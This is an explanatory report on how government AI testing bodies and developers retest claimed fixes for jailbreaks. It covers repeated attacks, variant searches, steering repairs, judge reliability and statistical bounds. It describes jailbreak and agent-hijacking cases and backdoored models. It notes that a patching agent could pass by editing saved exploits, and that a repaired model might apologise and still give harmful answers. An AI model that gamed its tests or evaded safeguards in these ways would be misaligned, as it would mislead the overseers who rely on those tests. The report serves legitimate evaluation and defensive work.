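# Can government AI testing bodies verify that a vulnerability has been fixed?

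## Government testing bodies and what it means to fix a vulnerability

Government AI testing bodies are public organisations that examine advanced AI models, often before release, for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of their work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They often find jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that get past a model's safeguards and obtain help the developer meant the model to refuse. The testers report the jailbreak, and the developer changes something and then says the problem is fixed.

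When a developer says it has fixed a vulnerability, someone has to decide whether to believe it. That may be the tester who found the jailbreak, a minister answering questions in Parliament, or a hospital about to buy the system. According to Computer Weekly, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in December 2025 that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The testers can vouch for the vulnerabilities they found, but the company makes the fixes internally and shows them only what it chooses to.

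### Two bodies that work by agreement

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), the written statement announcing the change, limited its remit to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written parliamentary answer. Narayan described its job as building evidence about risks, assessing safeguards and suggesting mitigations, which are changes meant to stop a vulnerability or reduce the harm it can do.

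The institute can only suggest fixes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power even to make a company hand over a model. Its dependence on goodwill became clear in the autumn of 2026. Politico reported in September that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed any general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though the institute had published a letter in September saying that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan announced that testing of the latest models was under way, but added that a country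 relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Such an interruption could make it especially hard to check fixes. If the institute had reported a jailbreak in an unreleased model just before the interruption, it could not have tested the developer's fix until the interruption ended.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI have had partnerships with CAISI since 2024, now under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST describes the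 result of the testing as "voluntary product improvements".

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its work use the older name. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

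A separate American process, also voluntary, began in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. It asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified measure of their cyber capabilities. This measure does not show whether a developer has repaired a model's safeguards.

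Neither testing body can order a developer to act when the two disagree. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. They may differ over a fix, with the testers thinking the vulnerability is still open and the company thinking it has closed it. Testers outside government face the same problem. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that companies listen but contest the severity of findings, set the timetable for repairs alone and do not guarantee that they will act. A government body has more standing than a non-profit, but it cannot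 compel a repair under a voluntary agreement either.

The agreements do give testing bodies access, which can be extensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes both bodies testing its systems at several stages of development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. This is called grey-box access, meaning that the tester sees some internal information that ordinary users do not. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with giving the institute the access the work required.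 However, a testing body that publicly disputes a fix may jeopardize the access it would need to prove its point.

### Where a developer can make a fix

An AI product consists of a model and many supporting systems. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguishes changes to the model itself from tools that sit outside it. Parsons (2026) quotes this passage in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*.

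In refusal training, the developer shows the model many prohibited requests with suitable refusals and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it tends to decline. Unlearning also changes the model, but is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether. A classifier is a separate model that reads what the user sends or what the main model writes, and blocks or flags whatever looks prohibited. Engineers have to translate a written policy on what counts as prohibited into training examples and thresholds for the classifier. Access limits determine who may use a model or feature, and account bans remove users with many flagged requests.

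A developer can respond to a jailbreak report at any of these points. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering changes in the product, and others led to changes in policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers. One group of reports described configuration problems that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. In those cases the model may have behaved as intended, because the weakness was in the system around it.

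A tester has to check different things depending on where the developer made the fix. If the developer trains a classifier to catch an attack, the model itself may be as vulnerable as before, and the attack may work again wherever the model runs without that classifier. An account ban stops one user, but others can still use the jailbreak. Retraining changes the model itself, but it can also change how the model responds to other prompts, so a tester has more to check.

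Developers also switch off some layers of safeguards for government tests. OpenAI disabled its account bans for UK AISI so that the team could keep attacking long after an ordinary user would have lost access. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure what the models can do. These tests help judge how much harm a jailbreak could cause, but they cannot show that a repaired safeguard works if that safeguard is switched off.

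### Why a jailbreak is unlike a software bug

The word "fix" comes from ordinary software, where it often has a fairly exact meaning. Suppose a program lets any user open any other user's files because a programmer forgot to check who owns them. An engineer adds the check and issues a new version. Another engineer can read the changed lines and see why the old attack must now fail. Software repairs sometimes go wrong, and similar flaws may exist elsewhere, but the reviewer has specific code to inspect.

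A jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned. The model's tendency to refuse is spread across a vast number of weights that training adjusted together, and it is not written anywhere as an explicit rule. When a developer retrains the model against a reported attack, the weights change, and the developer hopes the model will also resist similar attacks. Nobody can yet confirm this reliably by inspecting the weights, so testers have to try attacks and observe the results.

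Retesting a flaw is less conclusive for an AI model than for ordinary software, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears, alongside the usual details of the system, the time and how to reproduce the flaw. Without a rate from before the fix, testers can't tell whether the fix has lowered it.

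CAISI found one attack that used both kinds of weakness. In July 2025 the centre worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its team found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which material from an attacker tricks the AI into serving the attacker. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

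OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. It does not say which link in the attack chain it repaired, and its post does not mention a retest by CAISI. Breaking any one link would have stopped this attack. If OpenAI repaired the two software flaws, an engineer could check that work by reading the code, but the agent might still be susceptible to hijacking, which an attacker could exploit through another pair of flaws. Since about half of attempts failed before any repair, a single failed attempt afterwards would have been weak evidence of a fix.

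Sources disagree about how far the methods of software security carry over to AI. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that adapting the existing reporting processes is "doomed to fail". UK AISI and the NCSC are more hopeful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they suggested that bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, could help with AI safeguards much as disclosure helps with software. However, a better way to report flaws to developers does not make the fixes easier to inspect.

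How hard jailbreaks are to fix is also disputed. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These positions may conflict less than they seem to if a developer can teach a classifier to recognise a family of attacks long before it can make the underlying model resist them. Either way, a claim to have blocked a whole class is much broader than a claim to have blocked one example, and it needs different evidence.

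### What "fixed" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a bookshop's AI assistant may discuss any detective novel but must never reveal who did it. A tester discovers that the assistant names the murderer if she asks for the last chapter retold as a bedtime story. She reports this, and a week later the developer tells her it is fixed.

The developer may claim only that the reported attack no longer works. To check this, the tester needs her original request, the same novel and the repaired assistant as customers use it. She also has to repeat the request enough times to notice if the attack still works sometimes. This claim is the easiest to check, but a developer could make it true just by blocking the words "bedtime story".

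A broad claim is that similar attacks no longer work either. To check it, the tester must try other novels and other disguises, such as a puppet play or an obituary of the victim. Ideally, she should know how the repair works so that she can aim at its weak points. She can report how many people tried, for how many hours, with which methods, and what they found, but she cannot rule out every disguise. The developer also has to define "similar", or people will argue over whether a new bypass counts. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a broad claim without limits would have been false for all of them.

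The risk claim is that the remaining danger is low enough for the system to be used. To support it, the bookshop needs facts that attacking the assistant can't provide, such as how many customers want to cheat, whether anyone would notice them doing it, and how much a spoiled ending matters. It might reasonably keep the assistant in service even if the bedtime-story trick still works, since any customer can turn to the last page. The decision is harder for a developer whose model might help with a biological weapon. The developer needs evidence on how much harm a successful attack could do, how much skill and time it would take, and whether monitoring would catch the attacker first. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute published an example of how to assemble such evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

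Either claim can be true while the other is false. Blocking the words "bedtime story" makes the narrow claim true but may leave the broad one false. Banning every customer who asks for a murderer's name could lower the risk even though the trick still works from a new account.

OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI contains evidence for more than one meaning of "fixed". OpenAI improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found, which work across many prohibited requests without redesign. Success against that set supports a narrow claim about those jailbreaks. OpenAI also reports that the institute considered the full moderation system substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have been banned first. This is an argument about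 the risk from universal jailbreaks that still exist, and it depends on flags leading to bans in the live product. OpenAI had switched off bans for the tests.

A testing body can supply much of the technical evidence for a risk claim, but that evidence doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable. At present, AI companies largely decide that. They apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the evidence summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to make the decision instead.

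## How a fix is retested

Narrow, broad and risk claims need different tests. To check a fix thoroughly, a tester can keep a record of the original failure, repeat the reported attack, try variants of it, and have testers search afresh. She then checks that earlier fixes still hold and that the system still answers legitimate requests. A developer that says it has retested a fix may have taken all of these steps or only one.

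### Repeating the reported attack

The tester prepares for the retest before the developer repairs anything. In the bookshop example, she should save her exact request, the conversation that led up to it, the assistant's reply, the version of the assistant, and the rule that the reply broke. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), a mathematical paper on when repeated testing and repair can protect an AI system, calls for a similar record. Without the written rule, the developer could dismiss the problem by deciding that the old reply had been acceptable.

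Version numbers also need checking, because published information about a fix can be wrong. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) examines a flaw in CrewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. The official entry for the flaw gave no fixed version, and other databases listed every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe by inference. Garware ran a harmless form of the attack, which still worked on release 1.11.0 but failed on 1.11.1. Anyone retesting an online AI service also has to show that the version they tested is the one the public uses.

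The tester then repeats the original attack. Ideally she runs it on the old version first to check that it still works, because an attack that has stopped working for a reason unrelated to the fix will also fail on the new version. She has to run it several times, since a model's answers vary. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) run each software exploit ten times and pass a patch only if every attempt fails, because some software flaws also appear only now and then. Majumdar and Chavan say that a claim about a system with random behaviour should include an acceptable failure rate. The number of repeats needed depends on that rate and on how sure the tester wants to be.

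A failed attack can also mean that the test broke. The connection may have timed out, or the assistant may have been refusing every request that day. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs to ordinary software, therefore allows three verdicts: the exploit worked, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. An inconclusive run doesn't count as evidence that the patch works. Garware uses a positive control, which is a permitted action that must succeed in the same run before a failed attack counts as evidence of a fix. In the bookshop, the tester could ask for the plot of the first chapter. If the assistant won't discuss that either, its refusal to name the murderer isn't evidence of a fix. Garware also deliberately broke the test set-up in various ways, and none of them produced a false report of a fix.

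If the attack fails every time and the controls succeed, the tester has good support for the narrow claim on the version she tested.

### Looking for other ways in

To check the broad claim that a weakness has been fixed, and not just one attack blocked, the tester changes the attack while keeping its purpose. Choosing variants that test the same weakness is harder. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of software that contains language models, checks patches with variants of each exploit that share its root cause. Testers may not know the root cause of a jailbreak, in which case they have to guess which changes matter.

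A list of variants is also limited to what people thought of in advance, so the next step is to let testers attack the repaired system however they like. Both steps support the broad claim, within the limits of what people tried.

Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how often such a search succeeds against repaired software. They gave two AI agents 101 known vulnerabilities in programs written in C, C++ and Java. For each vulnerability, the first agent wrote a working exploit, and the second changed the program until that exploit failed. The first agent then searched the repaired program for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. Whenever it found one, the second agent had to improve the repair, and this continued for up to four rounds. A separate program ran every exploit and recorded the result, so neither agent could declare its own success.

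In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit. It found 68 bypasses, one each in 26 runs and several in each of the other 15. Four runs were still producing new bypasses in the last round, so a longer search might have found more. The researchers told the agent to look for a truly different exploit, but the software rejected only exact repeats, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs in which the agent found one. When three other AI models took over both roles, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

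AI agents wrote those patches. Human developers leave similar gaps, though careful engineers might do better than the agents. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers wrote exploits that still worked after the project's official fix. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives and must not write files outside the folder the user has chosen. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. The check ignored where the folder's name ended, so a file meant for a folder called "books" could still be written to a neighboring folder called "books-old". The developers closed this gap more than nine years later. A tester who only repeated the original attack in 2016 would have concluded that the vulnerability was fixed.

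A detailed report can make the repair narrower. In one run, a patching agent given a sample exploit closed only the route that exploit had used, while an agent given none closed more routes. A developer who receives one jailbreak from a testing body could make the same mistake.

One safeguard against this is to keep some tests secret. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote a separate set of exploits by hand, hid them from both agents, and ran them only on the finished patches. Of the exploits that the official fixes stop, patches from the full process blocked 84.7% on average, with failed repairs counted as zero, while patches from a single repair attempt blocked 78.1%. Several rounds of attack therefore helped, but some of the hidden exploits still worked. A testing body could also hold back a few working jailbreaks until the developer announces a fix. The drawback is that the developer can't fix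 the jailbreaks it hasn't been shown, and ordinary users may find them in the meantime.

Garware describes a case in which the original test would have given the wrong answer about a real release. PraisonAI is another toolkit for building AI agents, which can load extra pieces of code called tools. It should not run untrusted local code as a tool unless the operator has allowed it. After a report of a flaw, the developers added a permission check in two places but missed a third place in the program that did much the same job. Garware tested three versions, with a harmless marker standing in for malicious code:

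| PraisonAI version | Original attack | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Worked | Worked |
| 4.6.31 | No violation seen | Worked |
| 4.6.32 | No violation seen | No violation seen |

With permission switched on, the marker ran by both routes, so the tests were reaching the right code. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the second route under its own number, as a bypass of the first fix. Still, this is one case from a small, hand-picked set. Garware called the relevant functions directly rather than attacking a running product, and nobody else has reproduced the result. Garware does not estimate how common such gaps are.

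Both studies concern software, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it for model safeguards. A jailbreak has no folder boundary to check, and the bypass rate for repaired models could be higher or lower than 41%. Garware found the second route by reading the developers' code change, but a testing body can do something similar only if the developer explains its repair, and it can't read retrained weights in the same way.

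### Earlier fixes and legitimate requests

A new fix can undo an old one. After the last round of attack, Iranmanesh and colleagues reran every earlier exploit and rejected any patch that allowed one to work again. They also stopped the patching agent from editing the saved exploits, since it could otherwise have passed by changing the test. For a model, the equivalent is a growing collection of past jailbreaks that testers run against each new version. Models carry this risk because, as Majumdar and Chavan note, further training can weaken protections from earlier training. Rerunning old jailbreaks supports the narrow claims the developer has already made about earlier vulnerabilities, and it also matters after updates unrelated to security.

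The last step is to check that the system still does its job. An assistant that refuses every question would pass every test described so far, because it would never name the murderer. Le and colleagues give a subtler example from PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. A PHP function that builds lists crashed on certain mixtures of inputs. The official fix stopped the crash and still accepted mixtures that PHP is meant to allow, such as a number and a digit stored as text. A more cautious patch stopped the crash by rejecting these too. Both patches passed the exploit test and PHP's existing tests. The cautious patch failed only the test that the developers had written to accompany their own fix.

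Le and colleagues used such developer-written tests on 112 historical bugs. Of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit, 32.7% failed the developers' test. A patch can fail this way because it treated a symptom and left the cause, or because it broke a legitimate feature.

Testing legitimate requests shows how much ordinary work the developer blocked to make the narrow and broad claims true, but it doesn't support either claim. Whoever judges the risk claim needs this result because customers' complaints may lead the developer to weaken or remove a safeguard that blocks too much ordinary work.

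### Repairs to the model itself

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) applied several of these steps to language models in *PatchBench*. They started with 27,870 prompts from public collections and collected 400 cases, 50 for each of eight openly available models, in which the model had given usable help with a harmful request. People checked every case in the final set. These checks matter because there is nothing to repair if the model already refuses the prompt.

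The tested repairs are forms of activation steering. As a model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds to or rescales these numbers to make a refusal more likely, without changing the model's weights. The simplest form applies to every request, while newer methods try to steer only when the request looks harmful.

For each failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten were harmless: five had the same structure as the original, and five reused its alarming words. In the bookshop example, a harmless request with the same structure might ask for the first chapter as a bedtime story, and one with the same words might ask how detective novels came to be about murder. The first score is the share of harmful prompts, including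 the original, that the repaired model refuses. The second is the share of harmless neighbours that it still answers.

All four steering methods made the models refuse more harmful prompts. The four main models refused between 18% and 40% of these prompts before any repair, and between 58% and 96% afterwards. The repairs therefore worked well beyond the original wording, though in every case the models still failed to refuse some harmful variants.

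Every original prompt had succeeded before the repair, but the unrepaired models already refused a fair number of the variants. If a tester paraphrases an old jailbreak and the repaired model refuses it, that paraphrase may never have worked. To attribute the refusal to the repair, the tester needs to have tried the same paraphrase on the old version.

The side effects were sometimes severe. Before repair, the models answered at least 97% of the harmless neighbours. After repair with the simplest method, Gemma 4B, a small Google model, refused 87% of the harmful prompts but answered only 28% of the harmless neighbours. With another method, the same model refused almost as many harmful prompts and still answered 87% of the harmless neighbours. The two repairs would have looked about equal in a test that used only harmful prompts.

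General exams can miss this damage. Canesse and colleagues also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. One of the selective methods lowered the score of Meta's Llama 8B by only 0.07 percentage points but cut the share of harmless neighbours the model answered from 97% to 71%. On Mistral 7B, by contrast, a different method lowered the exam score by almost 12 points, but the model still answered 96% of harmless neighbours. A retest of legitimate requests should therefore include both requests close to the repaired failure and a broad sample of ordinary work.

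PatchBench shows that a repair to a model can leave part of a vulnerability unfixed and also change behavior it should have left alone. Its percentages don't carry over to the products that government bodies test, because the results come from mostly small models, direct access to their internals, and harmful requests from public datasets. A commercial system also has classifiers and account bans, and a determined attacker would do more than paraphrase requests.

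Retraining raises a similar concern. *Patcher* (2026) studies backdoored models, in which someone has planted a secret trigger during training that switches off the model's refusals. It reports that repairs by further training usually fit the single reported example too closely, so the symptom disappears but the fault's cause remains and the fault can return in another context. The paper proposes its own repair method, so it may overstate the weaknesses of the alternatives, and a planted trigger differs from an ordinary jailbreak. Even so, a tester should expect this kind of failure whenever a developer has trained a model on the exact attack she reported.

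### A contract between versions

A testing body could turn these checks into a standing requirement for each new version. Majumdar and Chavan call their proposal for this a verification contract. It consists of two growing lists. List A holds attacks that testers have found and accepted as real, and list B holds harmless requests. Before an updated filter goes into use, it has to satisfy two conditions, where c(x) = 1 means that the filter blocks prompt x and c(x) = 0 means that it lets x through:

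- c(x) = 1 for every x in A
- c(x) = 0 for every x in B

New findings join list A and old ones stay there, so a fix for the latest attack can't pass if it lets an earlier one through again. List B prevents the developer from passing by blocking everything. A demonstration version, written in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, works on attacks from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses.

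The contract grew out of a theorem about testing and repair. Suppose there are N possible attacks on a system, and each round of testing has at least some fixed chance ε of finding each unrepaired attack. Suppose also that the developer repairs every attack that testers find, and that no later update undoes a repair. The probability that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows, so with enough rounds the developer will almost certainly repair every attack.

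Testing takes fewer rounds when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. With 100 attacks, one tried at random in each round, the paper's formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to stop them all if each repair stops only the attack that the testers found. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair stops a whole family, the average is about 29.

The theorem assumes these demanding conditions without showing that any real developer meets them. Real attacks also don't form a fixed list, because new ones become possible as systems accept longer conversations and gain new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that a developer might then eventually repair every particular attack and still have some attack unrepaired at every moment.

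The contract checks only part of what the theorem needs. A computer can confirm that a filter blocks everything on list A and lets through everything on list B, and it can repeat the check after each update. This supports the narrow claim for every attack on the list, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has added. According to the paper, a guarantee for a whole family of attacks would need a definition of the family and a separate argument that covers it.

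The two conditions also suit an input filter that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. A model that refuses a request nine times out of ten doesn't give a single yes-or-no result, so the contract would have to set a maximum failure rate and specify how testers measure it. Someone still has to decide what belongs on each list. Majumdar and Chavan say that software can decide whether requirements with a clear test have been met, but that judgements about whether something is harmful in context may need further review.

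### Judging whether an answer is harmful

A testing body may have thousands of answers to score after a retest, far more than its staff can read. Researchers usually score them with a classifier trained to recognise harmful text or with a general chat model. Both make mistakes, which can make a vulnerability appear fixed when it isn't, or unfixed when it is.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a trained classifier with three chat models used as judges. The classifier caught 97% of harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The chat models raised fewer false alarms on the whole, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If a model gave 100 harmful answers, the best of these chat models would flag 65 of them and the worst would flag six, leaving false alarms aside. If a developer used the best one before a repair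 and the worst one after it, the attack would appear about 90% less successful even if the repair had changed nothing.

Keeping the same judge doesn't remove the problem, because a repair can change the style of an answer more than its content. Gao added innocent framing around harmful text without altering the text itself. This changed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of the effect. A developer might train a model against a jailbreak and end up with one that apologises and then gives the harmful answer anyway, which a judge swayed by the apology would record as a successful repair.

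A claim of complete success deserves particular care. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) presents a small trained add-on that reduced the success rate of several jailbreak methods from 100% to 0% in a sample of 100. A single classifier, Llama Guard, scored all the answers. The add-on may work as well as reported, but the result would be more credible if people had also read a sample of the answers.

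Judges can also count a failed attack as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which models gave deceptive answers that sounded harmful, and safety classifiers wrongly classified them as harmful. In a retest, such an answer would count as a successful attack even if it gave the attacker nothing useful, and the testers would report a vulnerability that the developer had already fixed.

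Canesse and colleagues checked their judge, a classifier called WildGuard, against three people who labelled 202 answers. Its labels matched the majority's 92.6% of the time. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and counted four helpful answers as refusals. On balance, it made the repairs look slightly less effective than they were and their side effects slightly milder. The researchers argue that this hardly affects their results, because the same bias applies to every method they compared. That is a fair argument when ranking methods, but a testing body deciding whether one fix works can't rely on the errors cancelling out. If the body requires zero successful attacks, a single wrong label can change its verdict.

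Software tests have similar faults, even though a crash is easier to recognise than a harmful answer. Le and colleagues describe a correct patch that failed because the AI agent had edited the same test file the scoring system needed to change. To catch such faults, *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repair security flaws, compared its automatic checks with the verdicts of a panel of AI judges, and people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. Sometimes the automatic check had passed an incomplete repair or accepted only one particular solution, and sometimes the AI judges were wrong.

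Government testers could review disagreements between judges in the same way. They would still have to read some answers on which every judge agreed, because the same polite opening may mislead two automated judges. Gao recommends that researchers publish their judge's error rates on a sample labelled by people, and that they try to fool the judge before relying on it. For the most dangerous subjects, the labellers also need expertise. A layperson can tell whether the bookshop's assistant has named the murderer, but judging whether a set of laboratory instructions would work may require a biologist.

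## What a clean retest proves

Suppose the bookshop's tester repeats her bedtime-story request 300 times after the repair, and the assistant never names the murderer. Her controls succeeded, a person read every answer, and she tested the right version. The attack may still work on rare occasions, but she can calculate how high its success rate could be before a clean result like hers became unlikely.

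### Repeating one attack

Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians commonly ask which value of p would bring that likelihood down to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

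p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A retest with no successes in n tries gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were above that bound, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. For more than about 30 tries, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For the tester's 300 tries, the bound is about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or 37%.

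| Clean tries in the retest | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The bound is a cautious limit, and the attack may have stopped working altogether. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, because calculating that chance requires knowing how well such repairs usually work.

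The number of tries a tester needs depends on the claim. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time before the repair. At that rate, five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time, so they would be fair evidence that the rate had fallen. To show that it had fallen below 1%, CAISI would need 299 failures in a row. Le and colleagues ran each software exploit ten times. Ten runs would almost certainly catch a flaw that appears half the time, but would have about an 82% chance of missing one that appears in one run out of fifty.

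Jailbreaks that rarely succeed can still be useful to an attacker. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes a universal jailbreak that UK AISI developed for prohibited cyber requests. The jailbreak scored 0.778 on pass@200, which normally counts a request as answered if at least one of 200 tries succeeds. If every request had been equally vulnerable, that score would mean a success rate of about 0.75% per try. At that rate, ten tries would all fail 93% of the time, and even 300 would all fail about 10% of the time. The real rates probably varied a lot between requests. An attacker who needs 200 tries also gives the developer many chances to detect them through monitoring, so jailbreaks with low success rates matter more where account bans are slow or easy to evade.

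Three hundred tries are weaker evidence if they aren't independent. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, the tester learns no more from repeating a request 300 times than from sending it once. Rewording the request helps only if the new versions test different things. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 ideas, each in ten wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 30 independent tries, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

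A judge that misses harmful answers also raises the upper bound on the true success rate. In Gao's comparison, the best chat model caught 65% of harmful answers and the worst caught 6%. If the judge found no successes in 300 attempts, the bound would be about 1.5% with the best model and about 17% with the worst.

### Searching for a new attack

When testers search for new attacks, a clean result means they found nothing in a certain number of hours. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, averaging one every m hours, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−T/m), where e is about 2.718. That chance falls to 5% when T is about three times m. So at 95% confidence, T hours without a discovery rule out only average discovery times shorter than about T/3.

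UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Suppose a developer repairs a system whose first jailbreak took that long to find, and testers then search for another 12 hours without success. That result shows only that finding a jailbreak now takes at least four hours on average. If the average were still six hours, a 12-hour search would find nothing 14% of the time. The testers need 18 hours without a jailbreak to exclude an average below six. If the developer says the system is now ten times harder to break, they need about 180 hours to exclude an average below 60.

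Even the 18-hour figure is right only if the average was six hours before the repair. One discovery can't establish that, because the first testers may have been lucky or unlucky. If testers search an unchanged system twice at the same constant rate, the chance that the second search takes at least k times as long as the first is 1/(1 + k). So even if the repair did nothing, the second search would take at least three times as long one time in four. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a k of 19, or 114 clean hours after a six-hour discovery. Timing several separate searches before the repair would give the testers a better baseline.

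These figures are an illustration, and real searches don't follow the assumptions behind them. The searchers' skill makes a large difference. OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the monitor it planned to use with GPT-5.3-Codex, and they found six complete ones, or one every 229 hours. UK AISI found one in about 10 hours. At the red-teamers' rate, it would have had about a 4% chance of doing so. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's red-teamers worked on earlier models, the monitor's settings changed along the way, and OpenAI scored the two efforts differently. Still, the company noticed that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. A report that 180 hours of searching found nothing therefore means little unless it also describes who did the searching.

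The rate of discovery can also change during a search. Testers learn how a system behaves as they work, so their first hours may be the least productive, and a short clean search is then weaker evidence than the formula suggests. A team that has run out of ideas can search for many more hours without learning much. Attack methods also improve between searches. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of UK AISI's testing, that the institute's attacks had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress.

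Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. A machine can try far more attacks than a person in the same time, but thousands of them may be versions of one idea, so neither the hours nor the number of attempts is enough to judge the search.

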